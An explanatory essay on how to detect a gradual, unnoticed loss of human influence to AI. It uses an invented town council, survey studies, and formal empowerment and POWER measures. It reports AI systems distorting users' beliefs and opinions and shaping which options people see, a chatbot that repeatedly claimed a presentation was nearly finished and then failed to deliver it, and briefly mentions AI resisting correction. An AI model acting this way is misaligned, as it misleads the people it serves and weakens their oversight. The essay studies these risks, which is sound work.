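# How to detect a loss of human control that people do not notice

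## What does it mean to lose control without noticing?

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the process and argued that it could become permanent. Much research on losing control of AI instead concerns systems that deceive their developers, copy themselves or resist correction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the science, calls that "active" loss of control. It also describes a "passive" form, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or stop overseeing AI systems because they trust them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose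 AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 empirical studies of dangerous AI properties but excluded passive loss of control.

An invented town shows what passive loss might look like. For ten years its council has adopted budgets that an AI system drafts. The drafts are good, and so are the results. The roads are sound, the swimming pool is open, taxes have barely changed, and residents tell pollsters that they are pleased. Each spring the councillors read a summary, ask a few questions and vote. They feel that they run the town, and legally they do. But the finance officer retired in the fourth year and nobody replaced her, and the old spreadsheets no longer match the accounts. No one on the council or its staff could now write a balanced budget, so if the councillors rejected the draft, they could only ask the same system for another.

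### Welfare, satisfaction, perceived control and influence

Whether this town has lost control depends on what "control" means, and in ordinary speech people confuse at least four things. Welfare is how well the residents' lives go. Satisfaction is how they feel about their lives. Perceived control is how much influence they report having. Influence itself is how much outcomes would change if people wanted or did something different. In the town, the first three are high. Influence is unknown, because a budget that suits the council looks the same on paper whether the council's wishes shaped it or just happened to match it.

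Any of the four can change while the others stay the same. A recession would make the residents poorer without changing the council's influence. Drivers might get angrier even as the roads improve. A council that gets the draft changed every time a member telephones may still believe that the machine decides everything, in which case its perceived control is too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a related distinction for individuals. It treats agency (the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices) as a component of autonomy, and notes that psychologists also stress a sense of ownership over one's actions. A person could lose the ability and keep the sense of ownership.

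We also need to specify who has influence and over what. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they insist that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The council might keep control of the overall tax rate but lose its say over which services bear the cost. The mayor might get everything she asks for while the residents get nothing they ask for. On this account, people can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

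### When delegation becomes loss

A town doesn't lose control just by using software to write its budget, any more than it does by hiring an accountant. Delegation means handing a decision to someone or something else while keeping the practical ability to take it back, and a society without it would get very little done. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, makes a similar point about individuals, that deferring to an AI does not always indicate disempowerment and is not a problem in itself.

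Delegating a decision becomes a loss of control when people can no longer take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies a stricter version of this test to humanity as a whole. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone does not qualify, nor does a temporary interruption. People could be disempowered in this sense while remaining numerous and prosperous and keeping their formal authority.

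The town shows why formal authority is a poor guide to whether people are still in control. The council still has the legal right to write its own budget, but it no longer has a person who knows how, accounts in a form that person could use, or enough weeks before the deadline to try. No vote abolished any of these. The finance officer's post was left empty, for example, which saved a salary. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, describes the same course across an economy, in which a series of small, apparently sensible decisions each save time or money, until the processes people live by can no longer be easily undone and nobody has the skills to take back command.

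In a middle case, the drafts may keep following the council's wishes for years after the council has lost the ability to do without them. If the members asked for more buses, next year's draft would include more buses. By the definition above, the members still have influence, but only as long as the system responds to them, and they could do nothing if it stopped. So for any such arrangement, we need to check both whether outcomes still follow what people want and whether people could take the decision back if they no longer did.

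### Why institutions might stop responding

The town's story leaves out why the drafts would drift away from what residents want, but Kulveit and colleagues offer a general reason. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems could not run without human labour and thought. States need taxpayers, soldiers, clerks, and police officers who might refuse an order. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages as customers. In the United States, labour has received around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work, these systems will no longer depend on people in this way, and people will lose much of their bargaining power.

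Competition pushes firms and states to rely less on human judgement, because a firm that insists on it at every step loses business to one that does not, and a state that does so falls behind its rivals. One institution also cannot easily make up for the loss of human control in another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jan Kulveit compares the result to today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they can manage without most of their citizens' taxes.

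This argument about incentives relies too heavily on the state's need for its people. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil and has remained one. Pensioners supply little labour and no soldiers, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, presumably in part because they vote. A defender of the argument can answer that these states still depend on nearly everyone else, so the example of pensioners cannot show what a vote would be worth in a state that depends on nobody. That answer is fair, but it also means that neither side has much evidence. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the effect of human participation is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen its absence.

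The same gap makes the outcome hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues warn that, for many of these systems, we lack external reference points for judging how far they still provide what people want. An engineer can check a thermometer against melting ice, but there is no society without human labour to compare an economy with, and the usual measures (growth, election results, opinion polls) are products of the same systems that may be drifting. Growth may be the most misleading of these measures. The paper describes a "relative" disempowerment in which people stay rich, or get richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks, and the prosperity hides the shift. A state in that condition might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services than any today.

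### Loss that nobody sees and loss that people welcome

People might fail to object to such a change because they do not see it, or because they see it and like it. The two cases require different evidence.

The clearest route to a loss nobody sees is agenda control, the power to decide which options reach the people who choose. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND who has modelled how AI could erode human agency, explains it in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. The AI shapes the list of options without casting a vote, and the people choosing never learn what it left off. In the town, no draft has ever proposed selling the municipal golf course, so the councillors have never voted on it. Boudreaux adds that the change could feel like "a convenience, a relief".

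A loss of control over culture may be even harder to notice. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing" because culture forms the preferences by which people would judge that something had gone wrong. By contrast, Sahoo expects people to notice economic loss when they cannot find work and political loss when their votes stop mattering. This contrast is plausible for work but seems too sharp for politics, because the town still votes every spring and the motion still passes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar scenario for whole countries around 2049, where elections are still held regularly but representatives ratify what algorithms recommend.

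A loss of control that people notice and welcome is different. A councillor might say, for example, that nobody in the building could write a budget any more, and be glad of it. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by an OpenAI employee published on Hyperdimensional, reports something close to this attitude about the whole economy. It says that if human involvement only slows a company down, its owners will stop steering it, and that the resulting end of human primacy is the most common vision of the institutional future, though people mostly voice it quietly. Expecting this outcome is not the same as endorsing it, and the essay does not endorse it. But an expectation this settled may produce as little resistance as approval would.

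The four-way distinction separates unseen losses of control from welcomed ones. In an unseen loss, influence falls while perceived control stays high. In a welcomed loss, perceived control falls along with influence, and only satisfaction stays high. In principle, a poll that asked people how much say they have could therefore detect a welcomed loss but would miss an unseen one, while a poll that asked whether they were happy would miss both. Publicity might remedy an unseen loss but not a welcomed one.

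A loss of control can concern outsiders even if the residents understand and welcome it, because they have given up control for other people too. Residents who later change their minds, or who were children when the finance officer retired, cannot revoke the arrangement. If it bound only those who still preferred it, an outsider who called them disempowered may only be expressing a personal preference about how budgets should be managed.

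Either kind of loss could last, because most ways of correcting an institution begin with a complaint. Sahoo argues that public consultations, boycotts and elections all rely on people recognising the loss they are meant to remedy. People may also become less able to object. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) draws on several studies to argue that interactions people find helpful can still weaken the independence and scepticism that oversight requires.

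### Would people really stay quiet?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios wrongly treat the public as static onlookers. He says they include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the feedback that slows them down, of which history has many examples. English textile workers broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have bargained and gone on strike over AI this decade. He also cites reactance theory, the finding in psychology that people who perceive a threat to a valued freedom become motivated to restore it. Because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently, he doubts that disempowerment would arrive everywhere at the same time.

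This argument is persuasive about jobs. A weaver knew that he had lost his living and that the loom was the cause. It would be strange if millions of people lost their wages to AI without noticing. But reactance, as Jedlička describes it, begins with a perceived threat, and the town's councillors perceive none because nobody took anything from them that they were still using. His examples show that people fight losses they can see, so the problem of unnoticed losses remains.

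Kulveit and colleagues also reply that protest has worked partly because states need the protesters' cooperation. A state that did not need it, and that could use AI to predict unrest and head it off, would have less reason to give way. Jedlička thinks this dismisses revolt too quickly, and he may be right, since their argument depends on a security apparatus that nobody has built. Yet he concedes that events could follow the gradual path for an extended period before unrest erupts seemingly out of nowhere. Unrest that came so late would do little to help anyone detect the loss early.

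Part of the critique helps anyone trying to measure the loss of control. If countries do diverge, the slow adopters become a rough comparison group for the fast ones, which partly supplies the missing reference point. Jedlička also warns that people respond more to their interpretation of events than to the events themselves, so the public may blame AI for layoffs that had some other cause. Public alarm can therefore be much higher or lower than the actual loss of influence would justify.

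### What an indicator is, and how it fails

We cannot observe influence directly, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The town gets one budget a year, and nobody sees the budget it would have had if the council had wanted something else. We therefore have to look for indicators, which are observable things that should rise or fall with influence. The number of amendments the council makes to each draft is an obvious candidate.

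Suppose the council made forty amendments a year in the finance officer's time and now makes two. The members might have stopped reading, but the system might equally have learned what they want, leaving little to change. In the second case the indicator gives a false alarm, because amendments have fallen without any loss of influence. The indicator can also miss a real loss. The council might still make forty amendments, all to benches, bus shelters and the Christmas lights, while its members approve the debt schedule and pension assumptions, which fix most of the spending, without reading them.

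The underlying problem is what researchers call construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. This is hard to achieve even in a laboratory. None of the 19 studies that Uuk and colleagues graded was sound enough, across all their tests of validity, to support a strong judgement that a dangerous property was present. Those studies examined AI systems that an experimenter could run repeatedly, which is not possible with a town council.

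A false alarm wastes an inquiry, and perhaps some of the benefit of a good arrangement, but a missed loss is worse because it gives the remaining skills more time to disappear. This is a reason to tolerate some false alarms, though if an office raises them every month, people will soon stop reading its reports.

Boudreaux advises watching trends rather than single readings, since each act of delegation may be sensible and only the accumulation matters. Trends help when nobody knows what level is dangerous, but the same trend can have different causes. A steady decline in amendments, for example, could result from better drafts or lazier councillors. To tell which, someone has to disturb the arrangement, either by asking for a substantially different budget and seeing whether they get it, or by removing the system for a month and seeing whether anyone can manage without it.

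## Why might satisfaction surveys show nothing wrong?

Approval can stay high, or even rise, while people lose influence. Someone will still suggest surveying residents before taking away a contented town's budget system for a month, because surveys cost little, disrupt nothing, and are already used by governments and companies. Most of the evidence that approval can hide a loss of influence comes from individuals using chatbots, so it is better at showing how this happens than how often it has happened to a council or a country.

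### What a thumbs-up measures

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". Reality distortion potential exists where the AI could lead someone to false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that the government is plotting against them. Value judgment distortion potential exists where someone leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether their partner is a bad person. Action distortion potential exists where someone hands over decisions or actions that depend on their own values. The paper gives the example of a person who wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's position,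 they have acted against their own values, even though they understood the facts and knew what they cared about.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. Including moderate cases gives much higher rates, about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% for those about software. AI models graded the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of their grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on such a short scale.

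The study can usually measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript contains what the user asked and what the AI answered, but usually not what the user valued or did next. The researchers compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The potential for harm is always there, but most doctors do not abuse their position. A high rate of potential therefore measures how many people a bad adviser could steer, not how many have been steered.

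The researchers could identify actual harm only from what users happened to mention in the same conversation. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Users in the second group had often sent a message the AI wrote and then regretted it. These are probably undercounts, because few people go back to a chatbot to report that it misled them, and people who are still misled don't know there is anything to report.

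The evidence on approval comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of harm. Where there were signs of actual harm, ratings were below average when users had acted against their values or made moral judgements that were not really their own, but above average when they had come to believe something false. Part of this difference is circular, because regret was one of the signs of a distorted action, and people seldom praise what they regret. That problem doesn't affect the high ratings for false beliefs, where users still believed what the AI had told them and so had no reason to give a thumbs down.

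The high ratings could also reflect who chooses to leave them, since only some users do. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that encouraged them to use their own judgement. The same pattern appeared in every subject area, so people enjoying conversations about relationships more than fixing code doesn't fully explain it. The share of flagged interactions also rose over the year to late 2025, but this may only mean that different people were leaving ratings.

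AI companies also use people's approval to train chatbots. They often build a preference model, which predicts the replies people will like, and reward the chatbot for producing them. The researchers tested a standard preference model on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering ones were, so on this test, relying on preferences did not correct the problem.

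### Feeling capable and being right

People may approve of AI because it makes them feel more capable. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Google, followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day, through video diaries and interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives. One American business owner said that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. The same chatbot had once told her it would make a presentation for investors, said several times that it was nearly finished, and then, ten hours before the meeting, failed to produce it. She kept using it, and others in the study were just as forgiving of serious errors.

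These gains seldom extended beyond people's own affairs. Participants generally felt no more able to affect the labour market, the government or the technology itself, and a German actor spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. They would therefore have told a pollster that AI had given them more control over their lives, but little or no more control over how society is run. The people who reported the largest gains also tended to have the least stable lives, with little money or few friends and relatives to rely on. High perceived control in a survey might therefore partly reflect a lack of alternatives.

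Beacock and colleagues did not measure what their participants could do, so they cannot say whether the feeling was mistaken, though often it probably wasn't. For example, a father in Singapore used AI to learn about autism services and could then judge whether his son's clinicians were competent, so he had presumably gained something real.

To compare how people feel with how well they perform, we need tasks with right answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind before the right one. In the first experiment, some of the 359 participants worked alone and others could consult a chatbot. The experimenters had secretly set the chatbot to answer some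 puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

This last figure overstates the surrender, because some of those who followed the faulty chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. Its wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give anyway, and people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage.

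People with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. But the chatbot was wrong about half the time, so their overall score was only around 51%, roughly five points better than working alone. The chatbot raised their confidence about twice as much as their accuracy. People who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident than the rest, so a survey question about confidence would hardly have distinguished those the chatbot had helped from those it had misled.

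In the later experiments, time limits, payment for correct answers and immediate feedback all changed people's scores, but their accuracy still rose and fell with the chatbot's. These results may not carry over to ordinary use, where nobody sets a chatbot to fail half the time on simple puzzles. A person who has learned that an assistant is nearly always right may be sensible not to check it. But their confidence would be no better a guide than that of the people in the experiments to whether the assistant had started to fail.

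### Opinions that change without notice

Political questions often have no right answer to check opinions against, and people may think they reached an opinion on their own when AI has shifted it. This makes influence harder to measure, because if an AI shapes what people want, outcomes can match their wishes exactly even though those wishes do very little to explain the outcomes.

In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A third of them wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations of their sentences from GPT-3, an early large language model, which the researchers had set to support one side. Those who saw the suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for the side it supported as those who wrote alone.

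Their opinions also shifted, though by less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had written with the favourable model said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. The average opinion moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the favourable model's position and 0.19 towards the critical model's, which are small effects. The researchers made the model far more one-sided than an ordinary writing tool, and they measured opinions in the same sitting, so the shift may not have lasted.

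86% of the model's complete sentences supported its assigned side, but only 10% of the writers who already agreed with that side, and only 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. Most writers also denied that the model had influenced their argument. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without its help, so they weren't simply accepting text to finish quickly.

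*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) reports much the same result from two further experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's position, and most participants did not realise it. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, and opinions moved by about half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions moved even among people who did not accept the suggested text, and warning people that the AI might be biased made no meaningful difference.

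*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with an opinionated AI stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones it suggests. This resembles agenda control within one person's thinking, because the AI largely decides which arguments appear on the screen, even though the writer is free to reject any of them.

Since the writers don't notice the change, researchers have to detect it in other ways, such as comparing them with people who wrote alone, as these experiments did, or asking readers. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 writers wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from leading AI models, and readers gave about 2.9 million ratings of the results in the main study. The researchers also tested whether they could train the AI to distort writers' positions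 less without making people like its help less. This is worth testing because a resident might be delighted with a letter to the council that misrepresents what she thinks. If many residents sent such letters, the council could misread the town's opinion without receiving a complaint.

### What happens when people find out

Perceived control can change quickly once people learn more about an arrangement. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked 1,198 people in the United Kingdom to read short descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some versions, human officials did the work. In others, an AI did it and brought benefits. A third set described the same benefits but added that the state could come to depend on the AI, that people might be unable to contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how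 it reached them. After each description, people rated their agreement with two statements, including "we are losing control over the important decisions of government".

On a scale from 1 to 7, the average sense of lost control was 4.14 when human officials did the work. It rose to 5.36 when people read that decisions were hard to contest, and to 5.43 both when they read about dependence and when they read that the AI was opaque. The share of people above the midpoint rose from 45% with human officials to 82% when people read about dependence.

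The version that described only benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points. This is roughly the pattern we would expect in a survey if people welcomed a loss of control. A pollster who asked only about trust would have recorded an improvement.

The experiment shows that answers about control depend heavily on what people have heard. It doesn't show that people can sense a real loss of influence, because they were reacting to a paragraph about a hypothetical arrangement, and a false paragraph would presumably have changed their answers just as much. If nobody has told residents that their town can no longer write its own budget, their answers are unlikely to reflect it. Plenty of people also feel a lack of control for reasons unrelated to AI, since the average answer was slightly above the midpoint even with human officials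 in charge.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, showed 52 Americans how they had used AI, based on about 140,000 messages from their donated chat histories. An AI model sorted the messages about personal matters into eight roles. In four of these the user hands judgement to the AI, for example by asking it to make a decision, and in the other four the user keeps it, for example by asking for a list of options. Before seeing the results, participants said which roles they used most. Only 12 named their most frequent role correctly; random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. Asking the AI to decide ranked fourth in the group's own accounts but first in their chat records.

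When they saw the results, 35 people expressed surprise, and 19 said they intended to rely on AI less for such judgements, though they may not have followed through. When it came to their overall use, 25 said they were using AI about as much as they wanted to, while 23 said they were using it too much. The group was small and unusual, since more than 900 people had started the initial survey. Still, a satisfaction survey might well have missed that nearly half the group were using AI more than they wanted to.

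### Questions that could still detect a loss

These studies suggest that a survey could detect some losses if it included questions with checkable answers, or measured how people's answers change when they learn the facts.

The simplest approach is to test factual knowledge. In the town, a pollster could ask who wrote the first draft of this year's budget, or who on the staff could write one if the system failed in March, and then check the answers against the town's records. If most residents believed that the finance officer still worked there, their sense of control would rest partly on a mistake. But most people never knew much about municipal budgets, even when humans wrote them, so it would be better to question the councillors, who ought to know, or to compare the answers with those from a similar town that has no such system. Good scores would not prove that people have control either,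 because they can understand exactly how little power they have.

A pollster could also ask whether people can contest decisions. In a pilot for their experiment, Wuttke and colleagues asked whether people could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state. Agreement fell by about 0.9 points among those who had read that AI decisions were hard to contest, even though their rights had not changed. It would be more useful to ask whether people have tried to change a decision in the past year, whom they approached, and what happened. Someone could then check a sample of the answers against the files. But contented people rarely contest anything, so the towns that most need checking may have hardly any cases to examine.

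A pollster could give a random half of survey respondents a short, accurate account of who now does what, give the other half a neutral text of the same length, and then ask everyone how much say they think they have. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much of their perceived control depends on not knowing who does what. The account would need careful wording, since an ominous one can lower people's ratings of their control even where nothing is wrong.

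A small gap would be hard to interpret without the other questions, because respondents might have already known the facts, which the knowledge questions would show, or might not have believed the account. It would also help to ask about satisfaction separately. If disclosure lowered perceived control but not satisfaction, people would be knowingly accepting the loss. If it lowered both, their earlier satisfaction had depended on not knowing the facts.

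Disclosure is a poor test for opinions that AI has shaped, though. In the autocomplete experiments, people's views still shifted after they had been warned, so people who learn about the AI's role might still sincerely say their views are their own. All these questions also require someone to know the facts already. For example, a survey can show that residents don't know how dependent their town has become only after someone has established that it is dependent.

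### Have contented people lost anything?

If a good survey finds that the residents are still content after learning everything, it seems odd to insist that they have suffered a loss. Anyone who insists on this claims to understand the residents' interests better than they do, which is the same attitude that people fear in a powerful AI.

Philosophers and economists answered a version of this objection long before chatbots. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox's opinion has adjusted to what it can get, so it is weak evidence about the grapes. The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar point about deprived people, who may learn to want only what seems possible. He cites a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly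 half of widowers but fewer than 3% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent, even though Sen considered the widows more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them to see it differently, and then they began to protest.

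These examples show that contentment can be weak evidence of how well someone is doing, and Nussbaum's resembles the disclosure test. But they are easier cases than the town. Illness and dirty water are bad for people whatever they think of them, so there was an independent standard by which the widows' answers looked wrong. The residents of the town are healthy and prosperous. The only thing they lack is influence, and the question is whether influence matters to people who are getting what they want without it. (Steven Lukes's argument that power can work by shaping people's desires raises the same difficulty.)

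In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people could. Humanity ends up under a kind of conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for someone judged unable to. Krook considers this an existential threat even if everyone is comfortable. To show that comfort is not enough, he recalls that slaveholders in the American South defended slavery by claiming that enslaved people were happy, and he quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, as saying that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

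This history is a good reason to distrust reports of contentment from people who profit from it or who cannot safely complain. It is weaker evidence that a person who really is content, and could stop at any time, has lost something that outweighs the benefits. Krook assumes that no reward can compensate for lost autonomy, and the example gives readers who disagree little reason to change their minds.

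A better reply is that influence also protects the residents against future changes. The drafts suit them this year, but if the system or their needs changed, it might be too late to learn how to manage without the system. This holds even if the residents are right about their present lives.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, try to specify more precisely when contentment should worry us. They describe "preference inversion", in which people experience dependence on AI as a preference. It requires three conditions together: the person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard, and discounts or denies the loss. Someone who can still do the task alone is delegating rationally, and so is someone who can't but accurately recognises the loss.

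The paper is theoretical and has no data on how common preference inversion is. But researchers could measure each condition. A survey can measure the preference, and a test without AI can measure the ability. Asking people to predict their score before the test would show whether they deny the loss. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, so the loss need not be permanent, but they worry that an emergency may not leave enough time to relearn it.

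Their definition of an inverted preference suits individuals better than institutions. The councillor who admits that nobody in the building can write a budget any more, and is glad of it, does not have an inverted preference, because he does not deny the loss. If all his colleagues felt the same way, they would all be rational delegators, but the council would still be unable to take the budget back.

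There is also a strong case for leaving such people alone. Everyone defers to others on most things, and not all lost skills matter. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite positioning, and acknowledges that the high ratings in its data may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Shaw and Nave say that surrendering to a better reasoner can be the best choice, and people in their first experiment did much better when the chatbot was accurate. The participants who told Beacock and colleagues that AI had helped them most were often those with the least other help, and taking it away would be a strange way to respect their autonomy. Preferences that adapt to circumstances are not always suspect either. Elster distinguished the fox's self-deception from a deliberate effort to want what one can have, and someone who gives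 up driving and learns to enjoy the bus need not be fooling themselves.

However, this case depends on people deferring willingly, and contentment alone cannot establish that they do. They need to know roughly what they have handed over and be able to take it back if they change their minds. Knowledge questions and disclosure can test whether they know. It is harder to learn by asking whether they could take it back, because people who have not done a task for years may have little idea whether they still can.

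## Can influence be measured without asking people how they feel?

The definition of influence doesn't mention feelings, so in principle we can measure influence by working out what would have happened if people had wanted or done something different. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, all of which work on small examples. Those examples also show where each method goes wrong.

### Counting the results a person can bring about

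In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed treating the world as a communication channel, where a person sends a signal by acting and the signal arrives as a change in the world. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, which is the most information the person's actions could carry into later states of the world. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to choose between two results.

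Take a drinks machine with four buttons that reliably serve tea, coffee, soup and water. Someone who saw only the cup could work out which button the customer had pressed. Four distinct results give log2 4, or 2 bits. If two of the buttons both serve tea, there are only three results and 1.58 bits. If the buttons do nothing, there are 0 bits. Formally:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing actions

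Here A is the action, S is the later state, and I is the mutual information, or how much seeing S reduces our uncertainty about A. Because the formula takes a maximum, the customer's usual order doesn't affect the result. A woman who has drunk coffee every morning for ten years still has 2 bits of empowerment, because she could have tea tomorrow. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not reward.

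Now suppose an AI runs the machine and has learned that she likes coffee best, so it serves coffee whichever button she presses. Her satisfaction is as high as the machine can make it, and her empowerment is 0. If the AI overrides only half her presses, at random, her empowerment is about 0.8 bits. This is less than half of the original 2 bits because, when coffee arrives, you can no longer tell from the cup whether she chose it.

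A woman whose drink machine ignores which button she presses may never find out, because she presses "coffee" and gets coffee. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of an agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. Her objective empowerment is 0 bits and her subjective empowerment is 2 bits, so she has lost control without noticing. A researcher could estimate the subjective figure by asking her what each button does, which is a question of fact, and the objective figure by pressing the buttons.

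Empowerment is a less suitable measure of influence in politics than it is for drinks machines. It counts only the influence that an agent can later perceive, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment—An Introduction*. A voter whose ballot changes a law she never hears about would score no higher than one whose ballot was never counted.

Empowerment also measures only the effect of what people do, not of what they want. If the AI follows the woman's tastes closely, it might switch to tea on the day she goes off coffee. Her empowerment would still be 0 because the buttons still do nothing, but she would have some influence over her drinks for as long as the AI kept responding to her wishes. A customer who would get coffee forever, whatever they wanted, would also score 0.

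### Options that are no use to anyone

A measure in bits counts results whether or not anyone cares about them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure called POWER that takes goals into account. POWER is how well an agent could do from its present position if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible goals. It excludes the value of the present position itself, because the agent has no control over where it already is.

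In the simplest example, each result has a random value between 0 and 1. An agent stuck with one result gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose freely between two gets 2/3, because it takes the better one. If the second result is available only every other turn, an agent that cares almost as much about the future as the present gets about 0.58. By the same arithmetic, a working drinks machine gives 4/5 and the machine that always serves coffee gives 1/2.

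Turner and colleagues developed POWER to study whether AI systems would tend to seek power, and proved that in many environments keeping options open is best for most goals. Applying POWER to people requires choosing which goals to average over, and the result depends on that choice. They point out that if the only goal is to be switched off, the switched-off state has the most POWER. Similarly, if a researcher's list of goals for a town included only smooth roads and an open swimming pool, contented residents would have high POWER.

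POWER also assumes that people make the best possible use of every option. A council with no finance officer would be scored as if it could write an excellent budget, because its members could happen to type the right numbers. In *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, David Krueger, an AI researcher and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that if an AI gave someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, that person would not be particularly empowered. The drinks machine's scores would stay at 2 bits and 4/5 even if we removed its labels. Krueger suggests that people also lose power when they become less able to predict what a system will do. On this view, an artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who prompts an AI and picks from the results.

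*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that both worries are justified. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. Under the first arrangement, the person can use each move to flip one of seven switches or leave them alone, but cannot reach any of the goals. Each move offers eight choices, so three moves give 9 bits of empowerment. Under the second arrangement, the switches are frozen and the person can reach every goal, but empowerment is only 3.7 bits. An assistant built to maximise empowerment would therefore choose the first arrangement.

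Their other example has two goals and an interface that delivers the right one 90% of the time. They then swap the results, so that pursuing each goal produces what pursuing the other used to produce. The person now never succeeds, yet an observer can still learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal from the result. This is a problem for any definition of influence that requires only that outcomes vary with what people want. A council that always got the opposite of what it asked for would meet that definition. We therefore also need to check that outcomes move towards what people want.

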